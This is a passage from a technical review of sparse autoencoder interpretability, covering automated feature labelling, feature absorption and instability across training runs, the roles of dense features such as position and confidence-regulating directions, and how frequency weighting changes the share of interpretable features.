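Some published labels are wrong, and a better explainer can fix them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to write labels and gives two examples. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was about third-person singular verbs, but text written to match that label didn't activate the feature. The trained explainer identified the trigger as the word "Hates" in film titles, and text written to match this label activated the feature more strongly than Neuronpedia's strongest example did. The other feature had a label about web development instructions, and text written to match it didn't activate the feature either. The feature turned out to respond to the programming language Dart.

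Other methods aim at features with more than one trigger. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that an explainer will miss these if it reads its examples once and writes one label. Their system proposes several explanations, tests each against the dictionary and revises them. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) also got better labels by using larger explainers and showing them more examples.

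There are signs of a ceiling, however. Paulo and colleagues varied both the explainer and the number of examples.

| What they varied | Median detection score |
|---|---|
| Label taken at random from another feature | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as explainer | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B as explainer | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 |
| Human labels, for 100 features | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with 10 examples | 0.71 |
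| Llama 3.1 70B with 60 examples | 0.73 |

People and stronger models didn't write labels that scored higher on detection, which suggests that the explainer's skill isn't the main obstacle. But the comparison is limited, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, and the researchers hadn't adapted their prompts to it. On simulation, the strictest test, people scored 0.36, against 0.30 for Claude and 0.29 for the larger Llama. Detection may be too lenient a test for a more exact label to score higher.

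The limit on label quality could also come from the evidence rather than the features. However capable an explainer is, it can't find a long-range pattern in short excerpts or identify an effect on output that nobody has measured. Methods that test candidate labels against the model therefore look more promising than a larger explainer with the same prompt. One expert in the DECODE study also wanted to test features by typing in new text and seeing whether they activate.

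Even a perfect explainer would not give every feature a useful label. If a feature has no pattern, there is nothing for a label to describe. With enough space, an explainer could raise the score of almost any feature by listing its triggers one by one. Such a list would count as a success under current scoring methods because, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge, they don't account for a label's length.

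### Concepts split between features

Training itself can produce features with arbitrary boundaries, as happens in feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains why a feature for words that start with S can stay off for "short" when another feature covers that word. The training objective penalizes every active feature, so the penalty is lower when the "short" feature includes the "starts with S" direction and the general feature stays off.

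One combined feature can incur a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate ones. Suppose the model's activation on "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions, each of length 1. Two separate features, each with an activation of 1, would add 2 to the penalty. A single feature pointing along the diagonal would have an activation of √2 and add only about 1.4. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training pushes the dictionary toward the single feature. In simulations, Chanin and colleagues still found partial absorption when the specific feature sometimes appeared without the general one, and they also found it in TopK dictionaries.

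The general feature now has exceptions that don't form a coherent concept. An accurate label would be "words that start with S, except 'short' and some others", and an explainer has little chance of guessing the exceptions from a few dozen excerpts.

Yet splitting of this kind doesn't always lower a score. In the DECODE study, one feature seemed to respond to every word beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except "state", and another responded only to "state". Each label matched its own feature's excerpts, and Expert 1 saw the problem only by reading the two side by side. Standard tests are poorly suited to finding it because few randomly chosen excerpts will contain "state". Paulo and colleagues suggest testing labels on excerpts that activate similar features instead.

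A feature can also respond to a set of inputs too irregular for any short label to describe. Kim and colleagues imagine two features that each respond to an arbitrary subset of mathematical terms. The label "mathematical terms" would be too broad for both and would not distinguish them. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) makes the related point that a label can describe a feature adequately and still fit many others.

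The experts found few cases of incoherent splitting, at most 57 features, but this is probably an undercount. By default, the software showed them only pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.40, where 1 means identical, and their final categories included only 23% to 44% of the split features in the reference set.

### Features that appear in only one training run

Features often fail to reappear when a second dictionary is trained from a different random starting point, though one might expect a feature that reflects something real in the model to do so. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their starting point. They counted a feature as shared if its closest match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both for the direction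 that switches it on and for the direction it adds to the reconstruction. For dictionaries of 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. With nine smaller dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small open model, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Features found in more training runs had better explanation scores on average, but many features found in only one run also had good labels. One of these was labelled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label scored 0.865 on detection. The feature's nearest counterpart in a second dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated label. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, but it shows that a single training run can miss an interpretable feature.

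*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 96 dictionaries for GPT-2. About half of the features in a dictionary reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs (stable), and about a tenth reappeared in 5% or fewer (unstable). Stable features were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a perfect explanation score.

Stable and unstable features also had different kinds of labels. Among features with reasonable scores, the word "substring" appeared in the labels of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in the labels of 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. Unstable features mostly respond to surface details, such as words beginning with "Tro", while stable ones more often respond to phrases, grammar and meaning. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from their labels alone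 with 88% accuracy.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that training a dictionary on more data can make its features more reproducible without making them easier to label. In one set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched those from a reference run on 500 million tokens rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. Explanation scores did not rise consistently with more data, and in several settings they fell. Within a single dictionary, the more reproducible features may still score better than the rest.

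Stability is still a useful second check, because a feature can score well even when the model has learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, some features still got high explanation scores, but hardly any of them reappeared in other runs.

### Does a missing label mean there is nothing to label?

Some evidence supports ignoring unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of features from the reconstruction and measured how much the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions worsened. Removing unstable features did little harm, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. Removing stable features did much more harm.

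Even unstable features reflect some real structure. Their individual directions change from run to run, but together they cover largely the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which they knew the true features. They spread 80 features over a 32-dimensional space and confined another 20 to a plane within it. Dictionaries recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane can be described with many different pairs of axes, and each training run seems to produce a different pair, so a single feature is the wrong unit to label in such a case.

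Some features that look dead can also be activated. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead and built prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. They activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, but only 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. Many of the activated features had understandable effects on output. However, most of the successful prompts contained only the start-of-text marker and one other token. The model normally reads nothing like this, so the result does not show that these features activate in ordinary use.

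A feature can even be exactly right and still make little sense in isolation. In a model's last layer, leaving aside a normalisation step, a feature changes the odds between two possible next words A and B by a factor of

exp( a (l_A − l_B) )

where a is the feature's activation and l_A and l_B are the amounts it adds to each word's score per unit of activation. As a grows, this factor can only rise or only fall. Now suppose that a model tracks the time of day in a story. Between dawn and midnight, "lunch" should become more likely relative to "snack" and then less likely again. No single feature can produce that curve, so the model needs at least two working together. Someone who examined either one alone might find only an odd fragment of a pattern, although the pair does a simple job. This argument shows only that such features are possible, not how common they are.

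## Are dense features noise, or part of how the model works?

Researchers at Anthropic write in *Circuits Updates* (2025) that they had often assumed dense features, those active on a large share of tokens, were noise. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argued in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of these features serve a function in the model. Google DeepMind, meanwhile, was developing a way to train dictionaries without dense features. The evidence shows that some dense features are part of how models work, but most are still unexplained.

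### Why examples reveal so little

If a feature is active on a third of all tokens, the excerpts that an explainer reads can be about anything. Excerpts of 32 tokens may also not show what they have in common, which could be the distance from the start of the document or how certain the model is about the next word.

Sun and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label one dense feature of Gemma 2 2B many times, using five examples each time. When all five came from the same document, the labels were specific, such as the band Greta Van Fleet or the *Beautiful Creatures* novels. When they came from different documents, the labels were nearly uninformative, such as lists of related items or concepts. An ordinary pipeline mixes documents, so it would produce uninformative labels.

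Dense features are also sometimes given labels that are too narrow. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists features that are active on more than 90% of tokens, including one with a label about climate change that is active on over 96%. That label can't describe what the feature does on most of those tokens, though it may fit the strongest activations.

Dense features usually get lower scores than sparse ones, though not in every model. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between how often a feature was active and how well its label predicted its activity.

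### How dense features arise

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced the problem to the way training enforces sparsity. Many dictionaries have a penalty proportional to L0. If p_i is the density of feature i, M is the number of features and p̄ is their mean density, then

L0 = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_M = M p̄

The penalty therefore depends only on the mean density. For example, a dictionary of 1,000 features has an L0 of 50 if every feature is active on 5% of tokens, or if 50 features are active on half of all tokens and the other 950 on about 2.6%. The penalty doesn't favor either dictionary, so training keeps a dense feature whenever it improves the reconstruction by more than its activations add to the penalty. TopK dictionaries have the same weakness, because they fix the number of active features without limiting how often any one feature is used.

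The older L1 penalty also increases with the strength of a feature's activations. In June 2024, Anthropic compared designs and found that TopK, which OpenAI had just proposed, produced many more frequently active features than the standard design.

| Design | L0 | Features active on more than 1% of tokens | Features active on more than 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 50 active | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
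| TopK, 20 active | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard, with L1 penalty | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The number of dense features also rises with L0. With 100 active features per token, Anthropic found dozens of features with densities above 10%, most of which seemed uninterpretable. The researchers called this worrying and recommended training with a lower L0, but they didn't think dense features were a defect in sparser dictionaries.

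In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which switches a feature off when its activation is below a learned threshold. They counted dense features in dictionaries of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, using about 10 million tokens. JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries had more dense features than Gated ones, but even in the least sparse dictionaries, fewer than 0.06% of features (at most 78) were active on more than 10% of tokens. Still, 78 such features would account for about eight of the features active on an average token.

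The share of dense features can be higher in smaller dictionaries. Sun and colleagues' figures imply a little over 100 dense features among the 16,384 in a dictionary for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, or about 0.6%. This share is probably near the top of the range for that set of dictionaries, because the model's last two layers have more dense features than its middle ones.

A feature's density also depends on the text used to measure it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) counted a feature as specific to a language only if it was active on more than 10% of tokens in that language's text. A German feature could meet that requirement but rarely be active in a mostly English sample, so the same density filter could remove it in one study and keep it in another.

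### Removing the dense directions and training again

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are only a by-product of training, using the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a TopK dictionary, found the subspace that its dense features span, and set the model's activations to zero within that subspace. They then trained a second dictionary on what was left. If dense features were only a by-product of training, the second dictionary should have about as many of them as the first. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an equal number of features that were not dense.

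The second dictionary learned almost no dense features when the dense region was missing, whereas the control dictionary still learned many. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training didn't get rid of dense features, as their number levelled off within about the first 100,000 steps.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop abstract from the same project, reports that the region stays much the same when training starts from a different random point, although the individual features change. A single feature may therefore be the wrong unit to label, as with the plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data.

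These experiments are good evidence that the dense features reflect something in the model's activations, but they don't show that the model uses it. A direction could vary on every token and have no effect on any later computation, and a dictionary trained only to reconstruct activations would still have to represent it. To show that the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and observe what happens to the output.

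### Why dense features come in opposed pairs

Most very dense features have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. For feature i, it is

s_i = max over j ≠ i of [ cos(e_i, e_j) × cos(d_i, d_j) ]

Here e_i is the feature's encoder direction, which switches it on, and d_i is its decoder direction. If another feature's encoder and decoder directions each have a cosine similarity of −0.96 with those of the first, the product is about 0.92. Two nearly identical features would also score highly, but the researchers checked for these and found none. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries.

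This is probably because a feature's activation can't be negative. A quantity that can rise above or fall below its usual value, like temperature, needs one feature for each direction. An explainer given only one of these features gets half of the scale, cut off at a point that may be arbitrary.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved a version of this for the simplest case, a single number x that varies from token to token. The dictionary reconstructs x as a constant b plus or minus some feature activation. When the L1 penalty is very small, the reconstruction is nearly perfect, so the best b is the one that minimises the total activation, which is the sum of |x − b| over all tokens. The median of x minimises this sum.

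If x is at its minimum on more than half of all tokens, the median is that minimum and every other value lies above it, so one feature is enough. Otherwise, values lie on both sides of b, and the best dictionary has two features pointing in opposite directions. A third would not improve it, even if some values form a distant cluster. Because the median divides the tokens in half, neither feature is active more than 50% of the time, which agrees with the 10% to 50% range that Sun and colleagues give for dense features.

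This is an idealised result, and the features active on over 90% of tokens don't fit it. But Dorrell also reports that Sun and colleagues found the pairs disappear in dictionaries whose features can take negative values, which supports the general idea.

Allowing negative values doesn't make the features easy to name, however. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained features with a positive and a negative side. Judges who didn't know which design they were looking at rarely found opposite meanings in the two sides, although pushing a feature in opposite directions did have opposite effects on the model. It would therefore be a mistake to label one side and assume that the other means the opposite.

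### What the dense features track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 features for every layer. Each class has its own automatic test.

| Class | What the features follow | Test | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4, in either direction | Sentence and paragraph features mainly before layer 10, the others throughout |
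| Context binding | One of the main ideas in the current text | Steering changes the topic in the intended direction in more than 75% of the cases where it changes | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which regulate the model's confidence | More than 20% of the encoder direction lies along the ten weakest output directions | Mainly the last layers |
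| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the feature most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | Dense only in the last layer |
| Meaningful word | Whether the current token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts the feature's activity with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction in which the activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 | An opposed pair |

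Several of these features would be almost impossible to identify from short excerpts. To find position features, the researchers projected the model's activations onto each feature's direction over 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and compared the results with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. One paragraph feature in layer 5 did not respond to line breaks the researchers had inserted for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks. It makes sense for position features to be dense, since a model always needs a rough estimate of how far it is through a sentence to predict when the sentence will end.

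The alphabet features are clear from their effect on the output. One of them is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. In the last layer, 114 features passed this test, and 21 of them were dense. The others mostly cover narrower groups, such as tokens that start with "br". Some of the dense ones have no opposed partner, which fits Dorrell's prediction that a quantity active less than half the time needs only one feature.

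For the meaningful-word class, the researchers used about 200,000 tokens of text already tagged with grammatical categories. Narrow categories such as verbs or articles predicted the features poorly. A combined group of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predicted them much better, with an AUC of around 0.8 for many dense features in early layers.

A feature can pass a test without being explained, though. The researchers chose the cut-offs to illustrate the classes, and a correlation of 0.4 means that position accounts for only 16% of the variation in a feature's ranked values. The principal-component class explains even less, because it identifies a direction by how much the activations vary along it, and the features in it generally have no obvious meaning.

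Sun and colleagues say they explained fewer than half of the dense features. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features, which would make the old view of dense features as noise partly right. Others may combine two real quantities, such as distance from a full stop and distance from a line break. The classification covers only one small model, with one dictionary per layer.

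#### Features that regulate confidence

The strongest evidence that a model uses dense features comes from the nullspace class. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activations by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Some directions in activation space hardly affect these scores directly, but they can still change the model's confidence because a normalisation step, RMSNorm, first divides the activations by their overall size.

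Suppose the part of the activations that affects the token scores has length 3, and a part at right angles to it, with no direct effect on the scores, has length 4. The total length is 5, so normalising it to 1 gives the first part a length of 3/5. Without the second part, the first would have a length of 1. The shorter length brings the scores closer together, so the model spreads its prediction over more tokens. A model can therefore raise its entropy, which measures this spread, by writing to a direction that has no direct effect on the scores.

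In a dictionary for the last layer, Sun and colleagues found that 99.6% of features had less than a fifth of their encoder direction in this region. Of the remaining 0.4%, three quarters were dense, and these made up 40% of all the dense features in the dictionary.

To test whether these features affect confidence, the researchers selected those with more than 30% of their encoder direction in the region, using one from each opposed pair. They replaced the model's activations along each feature's direction with a constant and measured the change in entropy on 10,000 tokens. Some of the features changed entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen features did, and feature 14325 had by far the largest effect. Removing the direction it shares with its partner, feature 13748, lowered the entropy. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers held the normalisation factor fixed, as expected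 if the model uses the direction to adjust its confidence through normalisation. The pair's combined activation also closely followed the model's entropy on ordinary text.

An excerpt-based pipeline would probably have classed this pair as noise, because the pair's activating tokens show no obvious pattern and the tokens it promotes are mostly odd ones that were rare in the model's training data. But removing some other features in the same class had almost no effect on entropy, so the 40% figure counts features in the right region whether or not their roles are known.

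#### Features that change their meaning with the text

A more surprising class is context-binding features. These are dense features in the middle layers, some of which stay active for long stretches of text. When the topic changes, the opposed feature in each pair often becomes active instead. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

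Sun and colleagues tested whether these features affect the model's output. They ran Gemma 2 2B on passages of at least 400 tokens and, for each pair of features, collected the phrases on which each feature was active. The model then continued each passage normally, and again with its activations pushed towards one feature or the other, at twice that feature's earlier strength in the passage. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each continuation as closer to the first feature's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

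The researchers counted how often steering changed the judgement, and how many of those changes went in the intended direction. If steering had no systematic effect, about half of the changes would go in the intended direction. The share was 76.5% for one pair in layer 12 and 81.5% for one in layer 13.

The judge also compared the continuations with phrases on which the same features had been active in other documents. For the 11 pairs with the best steering results, 2% to 5% of judgements were unclear when the phrases came from the same passage, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other documents.

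Sun and colleagues interpret these features as temporary storage for whichever idea is currently active. If so, no fixed label could be right, because a feature's meaning would depend on the document. They acknowledge that each feature might instead represent one abstract property that is hard to put into words. A feature for "background information", for example, would bring up casino facts in one article and something quite different in the next. The steering results would look much the same either way, so I would treat the features' influence on the output as reasonably well established and the storage interpretation as a hypothesis.

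### Anthropic's ten densest features

Anthropic's researchers looked at dense features in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers instead of rebuilding activations. Theirs had 30 million features and came from one of the company's Claude Haiku models. Their 2025 notes give plausible interpretations for six of its ten densest features. Many of the ten concern tokenisation or grammar, such as content words, line breaks, commas and places where a sentence could end.

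The researchers were surprised that these features existed at all, because they expected training with 30 million features available to break the dense ones into narrower pieces. They therefore suspect that all ten have some interpretable role, including the four they couldn't interpret. The evidence is at most suggestive, since the sample is tiny, they report no test of the six interpretations, and they offer the notes as informal remarks among colleagues.

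They also found no opposed pairs. The two features closest to opposite in meaning, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it could, had a similarity of only −0.14. Anthropic points out that there is no reason to expect pairs in a transcoder, because it represents steps in a computation rather than positions along a line. Dense features appear in both kinds of dictionary, but the pairing seems to depend on the method.

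### Training dictionaries without dense features

Smith and colleagues took the opposite approach and changed the penalty so that it discourages dense features directly. For each batch of training data, their quadratic-frequency penalty is

λ Σ_i p_i (1 + p_i / p_0)

The first part, λ Σ p_i, is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second part grows with the square of a feature's density and exceeds the first when the density is above the constant p_0. If p_0 is 0.1, the total penalty for a feature active on one token in a thousand is 1% higher than the ordinary penalty. It is twice the ordinary penalty for a feature active on 10% of tokens, and six times for one active on half of all tokens.

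Penalizing the squared densities without keeping the first part would be simpler, but it would make useful rare features scarcer as well as dense ones. The sum of the squares equals M times (p̄² + the variance of the densities), so for a given L0 this penalty would push every feature towards the same density.

The researchers trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most of the dense features without noticeably changing the densities of the others. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty at the same L0, but it still compared well with TopK and Gated dictionaries. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had warned that the loss might be larger, leaving a dictionary without dense features no better at reconstruction than a Gated one.

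The new penalty's effect on explanation scores depends on how the scores are averaged. The plain average over features showed no clear pattern, though JumpReLU dictionaries with either penalty did slightly worse than the others. When the researchers weighted features by how often they are active, dictionaries with the new penalty tended to score higher than those with the ordinary one, but Gated dictionaries did best at low L0. At high L0, the scores of the new dictionaries rose as more features became active, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

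### Does the penalty remove the problem or hide it?

One reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the update that describes the penalty, objected that dense features might be the axes of a region that the model uses all the time. If so, splitting them into rarer features could make the dictionary represent the model less accurately while improving its scores.

The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a feature follows position and is active on half of all tokens. With p_0 at 0.1, its penalty is 0.5 × 6 = 3 units. If ten features pointing in nearly the same direction replaced it, each active on a different 5% of tokens, each would have a penalty of 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 units, or 0.75 in total. The penalty would fall by three quarters, while L0 would stay the same and the reconstruction would be about as good. The new features might respond to position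 only in code or only in news stories, and an explainer might label them "code" and "news". Those labels could score well without mentioning position.

Smith and colleagues had raised the same possibility and said that Gated dictionaries might already be doing it. They were also unsure whether removing dense features was the right aim, since some might be meaningful and others not, and they hadn't tested the new dictionaries on practical tasks such as steering. Replying to the reader, one of the group called it plausible that something like this was happening. Another defended improvised training methods as long as the evaluation measures what matters. The reader agreed with that principle but doubted that explanation scores meet it. I think the reader was right about the scores, because scoring each feature separately can't show that ten features are pieces of one.

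The two sides of this dispute overlap. Senthooran Rajamanoharan helped develop the penalty and also co-wrote the paper by Sun and colleagues, which criticises such penalties as ad hoc and recommends dictionaries with space set aside for dense information.

Google DeepMind has since used the penalty in Gemma Scope 2, a December 2025 release that covers every layer of its Gemma 3 models. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), all the dictionaries in the release were trained with an extra penalty on frequent features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that an aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every feature with a density above 10%. The more frequent of the remaining features still score slightly lower.

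The collection also uses Matryoshka training, which makes the first part of a dictionary reconstruct the activations on its own. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* argues that this should help dictionaries find general, frequent concepts such as parts of speech, which ordinary training tends to break up through feature absorption. Gemma Scope 2 therefore combines a method that favours general features with a penalty that stops them from becoming too general. A noun feature active on a fifth of all tokens, for example, would have to split or become more selective.

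Gemma 3 presumably still tracks position and regulates its confidence, as other language models do. If so, that information must be either spread across less frequent features or left in the reconstruction error. Researchers could find out which by training an ordinary dictionary on the same layer, finding the subspace its dense features span, and measuring how much of that subspace the Gemma Scope 2 features reconstruct.

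## How does the percentage change when features are weighted by use?

A few dozen dense features are a tiny fraction of a dictionary of 100,000, but they can make up a large share of the features active on any given token. The interpretable share of the dictionary can therefore differ greatly from the interpretable share of the features active on a typical token. Most headline percentages are shares of the dictionary. Someone looking up which features are active on a particular text would probably care more about the share of active features.

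### Counting features or counting activations

Suppose a dictionary has M features. Feature i has density p_i, and y_i is 1 if its label passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. Then

count-based share = (y_1 + … + y_M) / M

frequency-weighted share = (p_1 y_1 + … + p_M y_M) / (p_1 + … + p_M)

The denominator of the frequency-weighted share is the dictionary's L0. If each y_i is replaced with an explanation score, the unweighted share becomes the average score and the frequency-weighted share becomes the average score weighted by frequency.

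The frequency-weighted share pools all the activations in a text, so tokens with more active features count for more. In a TopK dictionary, every token has the same number of active features, so the share equals the average of the individual tokens' shares.

Frequency weighting also makes it harder to raise the figure just by adding narrow features. If a feature active on 5% of tokens splits into ten features, each active on a different 0.5%, the count-based share includes ten features instead of one, but their total weight in the frequency-weighted share is the same as the original's. Splitting can still inflate the weighted share if the pieces get better labels than the original deserved, as could happen with a position feature.

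### Google DeepMind's argument for weighting

Smith and colleagues argued for frequency weighting in the same March 2025 update that introduced a penalty on dense features. Removing a dense feature that nobody can interpret is usually a bigger improvement than removing a rare one, but a plain average counts both equally. Researchers would hope that most of the features active on a random piece of the model's training text are interpretable, and only the weighted score measures that. The team recommends plotting both the weighted and unweighted scores.

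Their extreme case is a dictionary for activations with N dimensions. N of its M features reconstruct the activations but have no intelligible meaning, while each of the other M − N responds to one specific two-word sequence. If M is much larger than N, nearly every feature has an excellent label. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions, so such a dictionary with 131,072 features would have a count-based share of 97.3%. If all 3,584 uninterpretable features were active on every token, along with one two-word feature, the frequency-weighted share would be about 0.03%.

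Anyone who checked this dictionary's L0 would notice the problem, because the L0 would be nearly 3,600, far above the usual range. But a milder version of the problem can occur in a dictionary with an ordinary L0.

Smith and colleagues had a language model use each feature's label to estimate the feature's peak activation in each excerpt, then scored the feature by the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values. The weighted scores fell as L0 rose for nearly all the dictionaries, although they rose at high L0 in those trained with the new penalty. The plain averages showed no clear pattern. Within dictionaries at every sparsity level, more frequent features tended to score lower, but the dictionaries trained with the penalty still had some frequent features that were interpretable.

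Smith and colleagues also used weighted scores to compare ways of adapting dictionaries to chat data, but found the results hard to interpret because these depended so much on the dataset. The weights come from the text on which they measure density, so features common in chats count for more when that text is chat.

Scores don't always fall as density rises, either. The radiology study mentioned earlier found no relationship, and *From What to How* (2025) found that in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, more frequently active components were clearer on average. However, that study assessed clarity using the 20 images that activated each component most strongly, so a component could look clear in those and still be obscure in most of the images that activate it.

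High-frequency features did worst in Jedryszek and Crook's protein study, so weighting by frequency would probably have reduced the 12% pass rate further.

### An illustrative example with 79 dense features

Suppose a dictionary has 131,072 features and an L0 of 50. Of these features, 79 are uninterpretable and each active on 20% of tokens, and all the others pass. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a labelling project.

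When each feature counts equally, 130,993 of 131,072 features, or 99.94%, would have a usable label. But the 79 dense features, which would have none, supply 79 × 0.2 = 15.8 of the 50 features active on an average token. Weighted by frequency, the share with a usable label is therefore (50 − 15.8) / 50, or about 68%.

The result is very sensitive to the density of those 79 features, as the next table shows. Everything else stays the same.

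| Density of the 79 features | How many are active on an average token | Count-based share | Frequency-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.9 | 99.94% | 84% |
| 20% | 15.8 | 99.94% | 68% |
| 30% | 23.7 | 99.94% | 53% |
| 50% | 39.5 | 99.94% | 21% |

The L0 is realistic, since *Gemma Scope* (2024) includes dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with an L0 of about 50. The number of dense features is pessimistic, because it is about the highest that Rajamanoharan and colleagues found in dictionaries of this size. The assumption that all other features pass is far too generous.

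Weighting by use can also raise the percentage. If all 79 dense features passed and a tenth of the others failed, with failures unrelated to density, the percentage passing would be 90% by count and about 93% when weighted by frequency.

A uniform sample of features can give a misleading estimate of the weighted share. A sample of 1,000 features from this dictionary would contain none of the 79 dense ones about 55% of the time, and the estimate would then be 100%. If it contained exactly one, that feature's large weight would lower the estimate to about 57%. It is better to pick random activations from the text and score the feature responsible for each. Features then enter the sample in proportion to their density, so a plain average of their scores estimates the weighted average.

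### Is a frequent feature an important one?

Frequency shows how often a reader would come across an unlabelled feature, but it is a much weaker guide to how much the model depends on that feature. Researchers could instead weight features by their activation size, by the variance they explain, or by how much removing them changes the model's output. Any of these can replace p_i in the formula above.

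The choice of weighting matters a lot. For example, a made-up dense feature is active on 30% of tokens with a strength of 1, and removing it raises the model's prediction loss (how badly it predicts the next token) by only 0.0001 on those tokens. A made-up rare feature is active on one token in 100,000 with a strength of 50, and removing it there raises the loss by 6.

| Weight | Dense feature | Rare feature | Rare feature's share of the total |
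|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Frequency | 0.3 | 0.00001 | 0.003% |
| Average activation | 0.3 | 0.0005 | 0.2% |
| Average squared activation | 0.3 | 0.025 | 8% |
| Average effect of removal | 0.00003 | 0.00006 | 67% |

If only the rare feature had a good label, the interpretable share of this pair could be anything from 0.003% to 67%.

The uneven results of the entropy experiment by Sun and colleagues suggest that real features can differ in similar ways, though perhaps not as much. That experiment measured only entropy, so the dense features that seemed to have no effect may affect something else.

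#### Weighting by activation size

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, weight each feature by its energy, which is the average of its squared activation over the text. They do this to compare dictionaries, not to score labels, but the same weights would work for labels. If h_j is the activation of feature j and d_j is its direction, scaled to length 1, the energy of the whole sum of features is

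E‖Σ_j h_j d_j‖² = Σ_j E[h_j²] + 2 Σ_{j<k} E[h_j h_k] (d_j · d_k)

Because of the last term, energy shares aren't shares of the reconstruction. Suppose two features are always active together, each with a strength of 3, and their directions have a cosine similarity of −0.8. Each has an energy of 9, which makes 18 in total, but they mostly cancel out and contribute only 18 − 14.4 = 3.6 to the reconstruction.

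Energy weighting would also make a summary barely reflect some real differences between dictionaries. Suvorikova and colleagues trained dictionaries from different random starting points on three small models, with two dictionary sizes for each, and measured how much their features disagreed. The lowest-energy features, which together held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement, while the highest-energy features, which together held 50%, accounted for 16% to 29%.

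A feature's energy, like its frequency, depends on the text. Dictionaries for a tiny model trained on children's stories disagreed slightly more on stories about families than on stories about animals. In the main comparison, 64% of that difference came from changes in the energy weights and the rest from changes in how the features matched up.

#### Weighting by variance explained

A single direction can dominate variance, which seems a natural weight because researchers already judge dictionaries by how much of the variance in a model's activations they explain. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along one direction. The cause is massive activations, extremely large values that appear at a few tokens and attract the model's attention to those tokens.

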